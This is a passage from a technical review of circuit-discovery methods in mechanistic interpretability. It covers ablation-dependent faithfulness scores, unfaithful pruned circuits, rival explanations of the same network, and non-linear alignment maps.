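ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. It removes one edge at a time and leaves it out if the KL divergence rises by less than a threshold. This requires running the model once for every edge.

*Edge attribution patching* (EAP) is much faster because it estimates the effect of patching every edge at once. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give its score for an edge from u to v as

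score(u→v) = (x_u − x_u′) · ∂L/∂x_v.

Here x_u and x_u′ are u's outputs on the original prompt and on a contrasting one, and ∂L/∂x_v is how fast the chosen measure L changes with v's input. If u's output differs by 2 and L rises by 0.5 per unit, the edge scores 1. The estimate assumes L changes at a constant rate, so a variant called EAP-IG averages the rate over several points between the two prompts. The analyst then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

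*Learned masks* put a switch on every node or edge and train the switches by gradient descent to minimise

error of the circuit + λ × number of switches left on,

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. Because it adjusts all the switches together, this method has the most freedom to exploit the score.

Suppose a network has 40 components that respond to the gender of a name. When the name is male, 20 of them each add 0.1 to the logit of "is" relative to "when", and the other 20 each subtract 0.1. When the name is female, the signs are reversed. The effects cancel, so the full network favours neither word. But a mask that switches off the second 20 leaves a logit difference of 2 for male names and −2 for female names. The resulting circuit favours "is" after male names and "when" after female names, with odds of about 7 to 1, only because the mask removed the components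 that cancelled this effect.

### One circuit, many scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders examined how much scores depend on the ablation, covering more variations than Zhang and Nanda had. A researcher has to decide:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to replace nodes, edges or whole paths
- what value to insert
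- whether to insert it at every token or only at some
- whether to start from the original prompt or the contrasting one
- whether to replace the circuit or everything outside it

No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same choices.

For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues measured a score of 87% by mean-ablating whole heads and keeping each circuit head only at the tokens where the circuit uses it. Miller and colleagues got much higher scores when they ablated edges instead of heads, and lower scores when they replaced mean ablation with resampling or ignored token positions. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version closest to the published hypothesis, which specifies both edges and tokens, had a median well above 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model does.

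The score also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gives lower scores for the IOI circuit than averaging the ratios.

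The scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider the extreme scores largely harmless. They tend to occur where the model's output barely changes between the two prompts, so the score divides by a number close to zero. If the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%, though the gap is less than 1. This explains the outliers better than it explains the ordinary spread, since scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points.

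The choice of ablation can also determine which circuit counts as correct. Miller and colleagues studied small transformers compiled from known programs, including one that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same on every prompt. Resampling preserves that information, so the edge seems unnecessary, but zero ablation removes it, so the edge seems essential. Earlier researchers had searched with resampling, then counted it as an error when the searches missed edges that are needed only under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit using the same ablation as the search, all three search methods they tested recovered it perfectly.

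The results of those searches were correct, but for a different question. In the IOI task, zero ablation tests which parts make the model output a name at all, whereas mean ablation keeps that behaviour in place and tests which parts choose between the names. Researchers can address this by stating which ablation they used and which question it fits. It is harder to deal with a search that finds a circuit which scores well without using the model's mechanism.

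### Pruning a network into a task it doesn't do

A promising recent approach to readable circuits ran into this problem. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections and less capacity to combine several functions.

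They then trained masks to find the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average value over the training text. At the same loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models with similar overall ability. The circuit for closing strings is small enough to draw in full, with 12 nodes and 9 edges.

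Gao and colleagues supplemented the score with two other tests. They deleted a circuit's nodes from the otherwise intact model, which badly damaged its performance on the task. They also used one circuit to predict a failure. That circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model misjudge the depth. The unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists, which is good evidence for that circuit. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

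However, the masks were trained to do the task well rather than to match the model. In February 2026, an outside researcher replicated the work with models trained on simple stories and tested the circuits the masks had found. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked readable, but several were inaccurate descriptions of the model.

One test used a nonsense task. In the real task, the model completes sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". The researcher changed the target to "is" for male names and "when" for female names, a rule no model would learn from ordinary stories. Pruning still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy. It needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task at a similar loss. The extra nodes are some reassurance, but a 30-node circuit is still small enough for someone to draw and explain plausibly. Other researchers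 had already found that masks can make image networks with random weights perform well, so a mask can contribute a good deal of the computation itself.

Circuits for the real tasks were also unfaithful in places. In a pronoun task, one head in the original model attends strongly from the last token to the name, as expected. The pruned circuit kept this head but none of the nodes that compute its queries and keys, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked without the model's step of finding the name, because the only value nodes it kept respond to names and hardly to anything else.

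Pruning changed the roles of some nodes by removing some of their inputs. One node responded positively to male names in the original model and negatively to female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. An analyst who labelled these nodes based on the pruned model would have described something that the original model doesn't do.

#### Two rules that fit the same sentences

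The researcher also pruned models on a simplified version of IOI, with sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Every sentence used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so a model could get the pronoun right either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender.

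One model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89% on mixed pairs and 81% on same-gender pairs, so it wasn't relying on the second rule alone. The researcher pruned it 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 runs that reached the target loss on the pruning sentences. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender pairs, as a circuit following only the second rule would. Someone who ran the search once could easily have published the wrong rule.

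#### The layer-normalisation loophole

Small circuits score so well partly because the last layer normalisation amplifies whatever remains in the residual stream, as it does when a single head is ablated. Suppose the stream in the full model has a length of 10, and ten nodes each write 0.2 in the direction that favours the right answer. Their total of 2 becomes 2/10 = 0.2 after normalisation. A circuit that keeps only two of these nodes writes 0.4 in that direction, but pruning also removes most of what the rest of the network writes. If this shortens the stream to 2, the signal after normalisation is still 0.4/2 = 0.2, so the circuit seems to match the full model with a fifth of the nodes.

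To close the loophole, the researcher froze the normalisation factors at their values in the original model. In the example, the circuit's signal would then be only 0.4/10 = 0.04. With the factors frozen, circuits were much larger at the same loss. They did better on same-gender pairs in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one. The researcher tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task and used them for all 100 runs, so the difference between the models may partly reflect luck in the choice of settings. Either way, freezing the factors didn't reliably make the circuits faithful.

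#### What the replication counts against

These results don't show that OpenAI's published circuits are wrong, because the replication used different training data and a different ablation method. The researcher switched to zero ablation early on because it usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss, but now suspects that mean ablation, which Gao's group used, would have been more faithful. With mean ablation, a circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have had about 100 nodes. Judging methods by circuit size and task loss alone is therefore risky, since in this case it may have favoured the less faithful method.

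The researcher blames the pruning and does not conclude that sparse training is at fault. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later reported a consistent result, that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models appear interpretable one at a time. Interpretable weights don't make a circuit faithful, but they suggest that sparse models contain structure that a better search could recover.

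### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Matching the model's outputs, rather than the task's answers, removes the incentive to invent behaviour. It doesn't guarantee that the score ranks circuits correctly. Geng and colleagues tested this with pairs of circuits of equal size, so that neither had an advantage from keeping more of the network. For each circuit C they calculated

F(C) = −(average KL divergence from the model on one set of prompts)

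Q(C) = share of the model's answers that C reproduces on other prompts.

Higher values of F and Q are better. A score *misranks* a pair of circuits when the circuit with the higher F has the lower Q. The ablation used to calculate F varied, but the one used for Q was always resampling.

They first made circuits without a search, using a program that swapped randomly chosen components of a published circuit for others. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 small completes a span of years, and the second year has to be later than the first. For this task, Q counts valid later years instead of agreement with the model. F misranked 4.4% of pairs with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation. A score unrelated to Q would misrank about half the pairs, so F with zero ablation was no better than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit it ranked higher had a Q 25.5 percentage points lower on average.

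Zero ablation isn't always the worst choice, though. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited versions, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs and zero ablation only 3.9%.

They then compared circuits that automated searches produced for four tasks in pretrained language models. Edge-SP is a learned-mask method. The number in brackets is the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from following the score when it misranks a pair.

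| Search method | F with resampling | F with mean ablation | F with zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

The losses from misranking were smaller than the percentages suggest. With resampling, the better-scoring circuit usually reproduced only one or two fewer answers in a hundred, and the test set had 100 prompts, so chance differences between the two sets of prompts probably account for some of the misranking. F and Q also measure different things, since a small change in probabilities can flip a nearly tied answer while a larger change elsewhere may flip none. But some of the failures were substantial, and switching scores didn't prevent them. In 144 comparisons between search outputs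 for these tasks, the circuit that scored better on KL divergence, logit difference and difference in probabilities had a Q at least 5 points lower.

#### Restoring the missing context

Geng and colleagues attribute the misranking to *context distortion*. The components inside a circuit normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and the ablation replaces those signals. A circuit may score higher because the replacements disrupt it less. This can happen even with resampling, because a signal that is natural on one prompt can be disruptive on another.

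To test the idea, they selected 100 pairs that F misranked on both sets of prompts. For each pair, they restored the original model's signals on some connections outside the circuits and left the circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair and checked each success on new prompts. In 96 of the 100 pairs, some restoration made F rank the circuit with the higher Q above the other. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough, which typically meant the connections into a single component.

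This is good evidence that small parts of the context can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is weaker evidence that context distortion causes misranking in general, because 50 attempts give a ranking many chances to flip. It would help to know how often the same procedure can overturn a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that restored signals may supply information the circuit couldn't compute, so they don't propose restoration as a new score.

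Q has the same weakness as the scores it is used to judge. It measures how well a circuit reproduces answers when resampled activations replace everything outside the circuit, so any distortion from resampling affects Q too. Q also gives resampling an advantage over zero ablation. Part of the rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than may come from testing F under conditions unlike those used for Q. The experiments therefore show that reasonable tests often rank two circuits differently, but not which circuit is closer to the model's mechanism.

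### Right answers without the model's errors

Scores that average over many prompts can also hide a circuit's failure to explain the model's errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model more than 99% of the time but explain none of these errors. They therefore measured agreement separately on prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong.

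| IOI circuit | Size | Correct answers reproduced, mean ablation | Errors reproduced, mean ablation | Correct answers reproduced, resampling | Errors reproduced, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published by Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Found by ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| Found by EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
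| Found by Edge Pruning | 256–268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

Guessing between the two names would reproduce half of the model's errors. Most of these circuits reproduced far fewer, because they gave the right name where the model gave the wrong one. All three automated searches aimed to match the model's full output, including its errors, so their objectives did not favour right answers.

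Circuits may match the model poorly on its errors partly because errors are rare in the data that guide the search. When Zhang and colleagues reran ACDC with half of the total weight on the model's errors, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. A gap between the two also remained in some other tasks they tested where errors were common.

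Another possibility is that models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, so a small discrepancy in the circuit can flip the answer. This explains some of the results. On difficult science questions, one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Among correct answers with margins as small as those of the errors, it reproduced only 46.7%. On IOI, however, the gap remained when comparing answers with similar margins. A circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced slightly more of the model's errors (69.4%) than of its correct answers (65.6%).

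#### Where the IOI errors come from

The strongest evidence that the published IOI circuit omits something is that adding attention heads to it makes it reproduce many more of the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads at particular token positions that would do this without spoiling the circuit's correct answers, and added 63 such head-position pairs. On 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Similar random additions raised agreement on errors to at most 41.3%. Biasing the circuit towards the repeated name, by enough to cause the same loss of correct answers, raised it to 20.4%.

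Many of the recovered errors depended on the object being given. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read at the object with information from a prompt about a snack, the circuit returned to the right name on 107 of the 137 newly recovered errors. The effect mostly passed through the S-Inhibition heads. The object changed how they read the repeated name, and the Name Movers then attended more to the wrong person.

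So the S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads do take part in these errors, but the circuit leaves out inputs to them that can cause the errors. Wang and colleagues' account, in which the model finds the repeated name and outputs the other one, doesn't explain why a bone or a snack would matter. This case study covers only one circuit, and reproducing errors doesn't prove that a circuit has the right mechanism. But a circuit used to diagnose a model's mistakes needs to reproduce them.

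### Different data, different circuits

A search can return a different circuit when someone reruns it on slightly different prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this with the *Jaccard index*:

J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them.

Two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges have a Jaccard index of 72/128, or 0.56. Running EAP-IG on 100 datasets drawn at random, with replacement, from the same prompts also gave an average index of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Rewording the prompts gave an average of 0.80, but only two of the three tasks had reworded prompts, so the two averages aren't directly comparable.

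Some of this variation is in the model itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt. An edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. EAP's estimates varied even more, often by more than their average. When a search keeps only the edges above some cutoff, this variation can lead to different circuits, because an edge near the cutoff can fall on either side.

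They also changed the settings of the search. For the IOI task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one variant of EAP had an index of only 0.07 with a reference circuit that summarised all the variants. But the circuits in this comparison had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits were poor, the differences between them show little about how stable a good circuit would be.

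Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index across resampled datasets is above 0.8. Seth and colleagues describe the circuits from EAP and its variants as highly stable across resampled data. The two groups may differ partly because Seth and colleagues' toolkit scores whole components or neurons, whereas Méloux and colleagues compare individual edges.

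#### Which part of the variation a better method can remove

Wu and colleagues separate two causes. The first is that EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the path, even if the activation changed at only one point. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path, where the gradient is 4, and rises to 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 1. EAP-IG gives 1 × (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by that step's change and adds the results, which gives 4 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, the activation's actual contribution. In their experiments, circuits found with CEAP on different samples overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG.

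The second cause is that a model may use different components for differently worded prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for matching a verb to its subject fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. A better estimate can't remove this variation, and averaging over the templates would combine several mechanisms into one circuit. Rai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that circuits for one version of a task failed on another. Wu and colleagues examined sparse training as a possible remedy but found no strong evidence that it solves the problem.

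How circuits behave on new inputs matters more than how many edges they share, so a low Jaccard index isn't necessarily a problem. The differently connected circuits that Makou and colleagues extracted were largely interchangeable. The 77 circuits in the replication of OpenAI's work weren't, because they gave opposite answers on same-gender pairs.

### Random and worst-case ablation

A search that always ablates everything outside the circuit can find a circuit that works only under that ablation. In the example with 40 components, the false circuit works only while all 20 opposing components are off. Switching half of them back on reduces the logit difference from 2 to 1, and switching them all on reduces it to 0. If a circuit contains everything that matters, switching outside components on or off should make little difference.

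*Stochastic ablation* uses this idea by ablating a different random subset of the outside components each time. *Adversarial ablation* looks for the subset that does the most damage. The developers of parameter decomposition adopted stochastic ablation first and adversarial ablation later, because complete ablation had misled them. They had found that, in a large enough graph, ablating important parts whose effects cancel can produce almost any result with very few nodes. They also say that varying the ablation removes the need to freeze layer normalisation. Many outside components stay on in most runs, so a circuit can't depend on a shortened residual stream.

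An adversary that can choose different ablations for each prompt can make a good circuit fail. Suppose 1,000 components outside the circuit each raise or lower the logit difference by 0.01, roughly at random on each prompt. The adversary can keep only the 500 or so that lower it on a given prompt, reducing it by about 5. To prevent this, the developers make the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of prompts, so that the random effects mostly average out.

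Circuits that pass such tests will probably be larger. An IOI circuit, for instance, would have to include the Negative Name Movers, because switching them on or off changes the logit difference, and might also need the supporting signals that Geng's group restored. Partial ablation can still put the network into states that no input produces, so passing the test doesn't rule out every artefact.

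Varying the ablation would not have exposed every wrong circuit in the replication either. Suppose a circuit chooses the opposite of the second person's gender. On sentences about a man and a woman, the parts of the model that follow the first person's gender support the same answer, so switching them back on doesn't worsen the circuit's performance. The circuit could pass under every ablation on those sentences and still fail on sentences about two women. Catching it requires testing sentences on which the two rules give different answers.

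## Several incompatible explanations of the same network

A circuit that follows either of the two pronoun rules can get a perfect score on sentences about a man and a woman, so a perfect score on these sentences is no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets the accepted criteria. The term comes from statistics, where if some data depend only on the sum of a and b, we may learn that the sum is 7 but not whether a is 3 or 4, however much data we collect. A test of a circuit can have the same problem. If two contradictory explanations both pass, passing isn't enough to establish that either is right.

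In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call two explanations incompatible if both serve the same purpose and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. To find out how often the usual criteria accept incompatible explanations, the researchers trained networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations.

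### Listing the explanations of a tiny network

One of these networks computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two ways.

They first ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits gave the right answer on all the test data. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. In each reading, a neuron's activation counts as 1 if it is above a chosen threshold and 0 if it is below. A reading is valid if, for each later neuron, some gate such as AND or OR correctly computes its value from the values of the earlier neurons. The circuits had 535.8 valid readings on average, or 45,543 in total.

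The other search started from an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues took two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate results. They accepted an assignment of results to neurons if the network's output matched the formula's output after every patch (an IIA of 100%). They found 159 such assignments, including some for each formula.

The same neuron can be read as computing different logic functions, depending on the threshold above which its activation counts as "true". Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the threshold is 0.5 and AND if it is 1.5. In a second XOR network, a neuron in the first hidden layer computes "not both" if the threshold is −0.003 and "neither" if it is 0.321.

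The number of explanations rises steeply with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of assignments from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no valid explanation. The circuit search skipped the largest circuits, so its counts are too low. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one assignment.

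Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though only up to four gates. This offers some hope for language models, which must reuse components across many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't narrow the candidates to one in their experiments either.

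### How many of the explanations really conflict?

The readings disagree less than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 valid readings of one circuit in the second XOR network, and these use only six different sets of dividing lines. Readings with the same lines give every neuron the same value on every test input. They differ only in what a gate would output for a combination of values that never occurs.

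The algorithms that fitted this network are also more similar than they appear. Of 56 candidate formulas, four had valid assignments. One amounts to "at least one input is 1, and not both", and another to "not (both or neither)". The same neurons carry the intermediate results of both formulas, with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two form a similar pair, and add a redundant check.

Some of the ambiguity also comes from requiring every neuron to be described as a logic gate. The neuron with activations 0, 1 and 2 counts how many inputs are 1, and a researcher who could describe it that way wouldn't have to choose between AND and OR.

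Other conflicts are harder to resolve. In the second network, either of two neurons can hold the result "at least one input is 1". Someone removing that step from the network needs to know whether to edit one neuron or both, but an explanation that names only one passes the test.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues allowed only simple links between neurons and the steps of an algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the links can be arbitrarily complex.

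Their starting point is DAS, which patches along learned directions. In general, such a method uses an *alignment map* φ, which converts a layer's activations h into new coordinates:

φ(h) = (z₁, z₂, z₃, …).

The researcher assigns a coordinate to each variable of the hypothesised algorithm, replaces that coordinate with its value from a source input, and converts the result back into activations with φ⁻¹. The map φ therefore has to be invertible. DAS allows only rotations and similar linear maps, but *causal abstraction*, the theory behind DAS, doesn't require the map to be linear.

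Sutter and colleagues prove that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead the rest of the network to each possible answer, with no ties.
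- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

They argue that these assumptions are usually reasonable. For transformers with random weights, they prove that the second almost surely holds, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, because some language models may be unable to produce certain tokens, but this seems rare in practice.

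The proof builds a suitable map one layer at a time, beginning with the activations that actual inputs produce. These activations are countable and the real numbers are not, so φ can map them so that no two of them share a value in any coordinate. Each coordinate alone then identifies the input (and any earlier patches), and a lookup table can convert that coordinate's value into the value of any variable in any algorithm.

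Next, suppose a researcher patches the coordinate for one variable. No real input produces the resulting mix of coordinates from two inputs, so φ⁻¹ can still convert it into any activations. The patched coordinate gives the variable's new value and the spare coordinate gives everything else, so together they determine the algorithm's answer. By the third assumption, some activations lead the network to give that answer, and φ⁻¹ can return those. There are uncountably many such activations, so the map can use different ones for each combination and remain invertible.

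In the IOI task, for example, a patch might combine "the repeated name came second" with a sentence in which it came first. The alignment map computes which name the algorithm would now output, then returns activations that make the model output that name. The map has then carried out the algorithm itself, and the model's later layers only convert the result into output.

#### Perfect scores on random networks

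Sutter and colleagues tried to train such maps, because a theorem that one exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. In their first task, a network receives four vectors and must output whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. They tested three-layer networks and used invertible neural networks as the alignment maps.

The most complex maps reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. Guessing would be right about half the time, since the answer is only yes or no. On trained networks, the IIA with linear maps fell substantially in the third layer for two of the algorithms, so a researcher might have concluded that the intermediate results were hard to find there. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer.

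For IOI, Sutter and colleagues hypothesised an algorithm with a variable that records the order of the names, and looked for that variable in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A non-linear map aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size. It could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task.

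These maps did not always work. One algorithm for the equality task simply stores the first vector, and its IIA stayed around 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small for it. In the IOI task, the maps also failed when the test sentences used names missing from the training sentences. A map that has memorised how to treat particular names can look perfect on new sentences with those names, so a test with unfamiliar names is much more informative than an ordinary held-out set.

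### Linear maps can miss what flexible maps invent

The proof no longer works if φ must be linear, but a linear map can't always isolate information the network uses. Suppose a network represents "yes" as (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and "no" as (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The answer depends on whether the two numbers have the same sign, so neither number determines it alone. Copying the first number from (1, 1) into (−1, 1) turns a "no" into a "yes", but copying it from (−1, −1), which also means "yes", changes nothing. A nonlinear map that first multiplies the two numbers could isolate the answer.

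This worry has some empirical support. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, though researchers disagree about whether such arrangements should count as non-linear.

So if a search with linear maps fails, the network may not use the algorithm, or it may store the variables in another form. A search with flexible maps may succeed because the network uses the algorithm or because the map has learned it. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and they know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility is too much. Researchers earlier debated the same question about *probes*, small classifiers trained to read information from activations, without agreeing on an answer.

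Results from training give some evidence for linear maps. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model starts to learn the IOI task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map had an almost perfect IIA before training began and throughout it, whereas the linear map's IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task. A measure that improves as the model does is more likely to reflect the model's computation. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify this intuition formally, and even the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the linear map may also have learned part of the task.

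### Two algorithms for group multiplication

The ambiguity has also divided researchers who studied the same kind of network, one that learns to multiply the elements of a *group*. A group is a set of reversible operations that one can carry out in sequence, such as the ways to rearrange five cards. The network receives two rearrangements, a and b, and has to output ab, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as b followed by a.

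*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the networks use matrices. A *representation* ρ assigns a matrix to each element of the group so that

ρ(a) ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. This generalises the clock-arithmetic method of turning the hour hand, because each turn corresponds to a rotation matrix. The paper reports finding ρ(a) and ρ(b) in the network's embeddings, the vectors for its inputs, and ρ(ab) in the MLP's activations.

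*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2023) uses the same experimental set-up but reaches a different conclusion. A *coset* is, roughly, a set of elements that share some effect, such as all the rearrangements that move the first card to the third position. On this account, the network identifies the cosets that contain the answer, which requires no matrix multiplication.

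A single neuron can do this with addition. Give each position j a number v(j), and let the neuron's input be

v(where b puts card i) − v(where a takes the card that ends up in position k).

The first term depends only on b and the second only on a. If the values of v are all different, the input is zero exactly when ab moves card i to position k. For example, suppose v = (−1, 0, 1), b moves card 1 to position 3, and a moves the card in position 3 to position 2. Card 1 then ends up in position 2, and the input for k = 2 is 1 − 1 = 0. Several such neurons can narrow the answer down to one rearrangement.

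The two accounts are hard to tell apart because both fit the same numbers. Each rearrangement has a *permutation matrix*, whose entry in row k and column j is 1 if the rearrangement moves position j to position k, and 0 otherwise. The second term of the neuron's input is row k of a's matrix multiplied by the list of values v. So the term is both constant on cosets and a weighted sum of entries of a representation. If the values in v add up to zero, as they do here, the term involves just one *irreducible* representation, meaning one that can't be split into smaller ones.

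Both accounts therefore predict that a network's weights will concentrate on a few irreducible representations. Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for the matrix account also fits the coset account, and that some of their own evidence fits only the coset account. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), a later study of both accounts, includes a lemma about functions that are constant on cosets and also use only the entries of one irreducible representation.

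Researchers still disagree about whether the network multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that it does, apart from a trivial case in which the matrices are single numbers. Finding ρ(ab) in the activations wouldn't settle the question, because a network can compute quantities related to ρ(ab) without multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b).

### Non-uniqueness in language models

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model. Three studies from 2026 looked for rival circuits by other means.

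#### Subsets of twelve neurons

Yavuz, who patched groups of 12 neurons to change the answers to two-step riddles, also tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer from "Scar" to "Simba" had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer on 3 of the 10 riddles where the full group worked in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

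Simple arithmetic may explain much of this, since the neurons' effects were roughly additive. If each of the 12 neurons lowered the model's margin for the right answer by 0.5, overturning a margin of 2 would take five neurons, and the group would contain two separate sets of five. Overturning a margin of 4 would take nine, and any two sets of nine would overlap. The results follow this pattern. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 riddles with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the data.

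If so, the subsets are not competing explanations of the model, because all 12 neurons push in the same direction. A researcher who presents the smallest sufficient set as "the circuit" has chosen arbitrarily from the 12.

#### Different circuits for common and rare words

Makou and colleagues' 75 circuits for a copying task were largely interchangeable. They also examined whether different circuits imply different mechanisms. They divided the models' vocabulary into four bands by token frequency in the training data and extracted three circuits per band. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different edges, which could suggest that the models copy rare tokens by a different mechanism.

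The circuits no longer looked specialized when the researchers ran them on the other bands. Edges found only in one band's circuits also helped on the others. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between prompts with common tokens and prompts with rare tokens also gave no sign of separate computations. Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference *phantom specialization*.

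Their tests can detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the tests showed that the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function. The tests could still miss very small differences, or differences between features within a component.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how one runs it. Some evaluations keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the component has even one edge in the circuit. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so much of the accuracy came from edges outside the circuit, and these extra edges hid differences between the circuits.

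#### Different choices by the analyst

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) started by asking whether, if a provider submitted a circuit as part of that documentation, another competent analyst would have submitted something compatible.

Mahale took GPT-2 small and the IOI task and varied seven choices, using only options from published implementations:

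- the objective that guides the search
- the type of ablation
- the contrasting prompts
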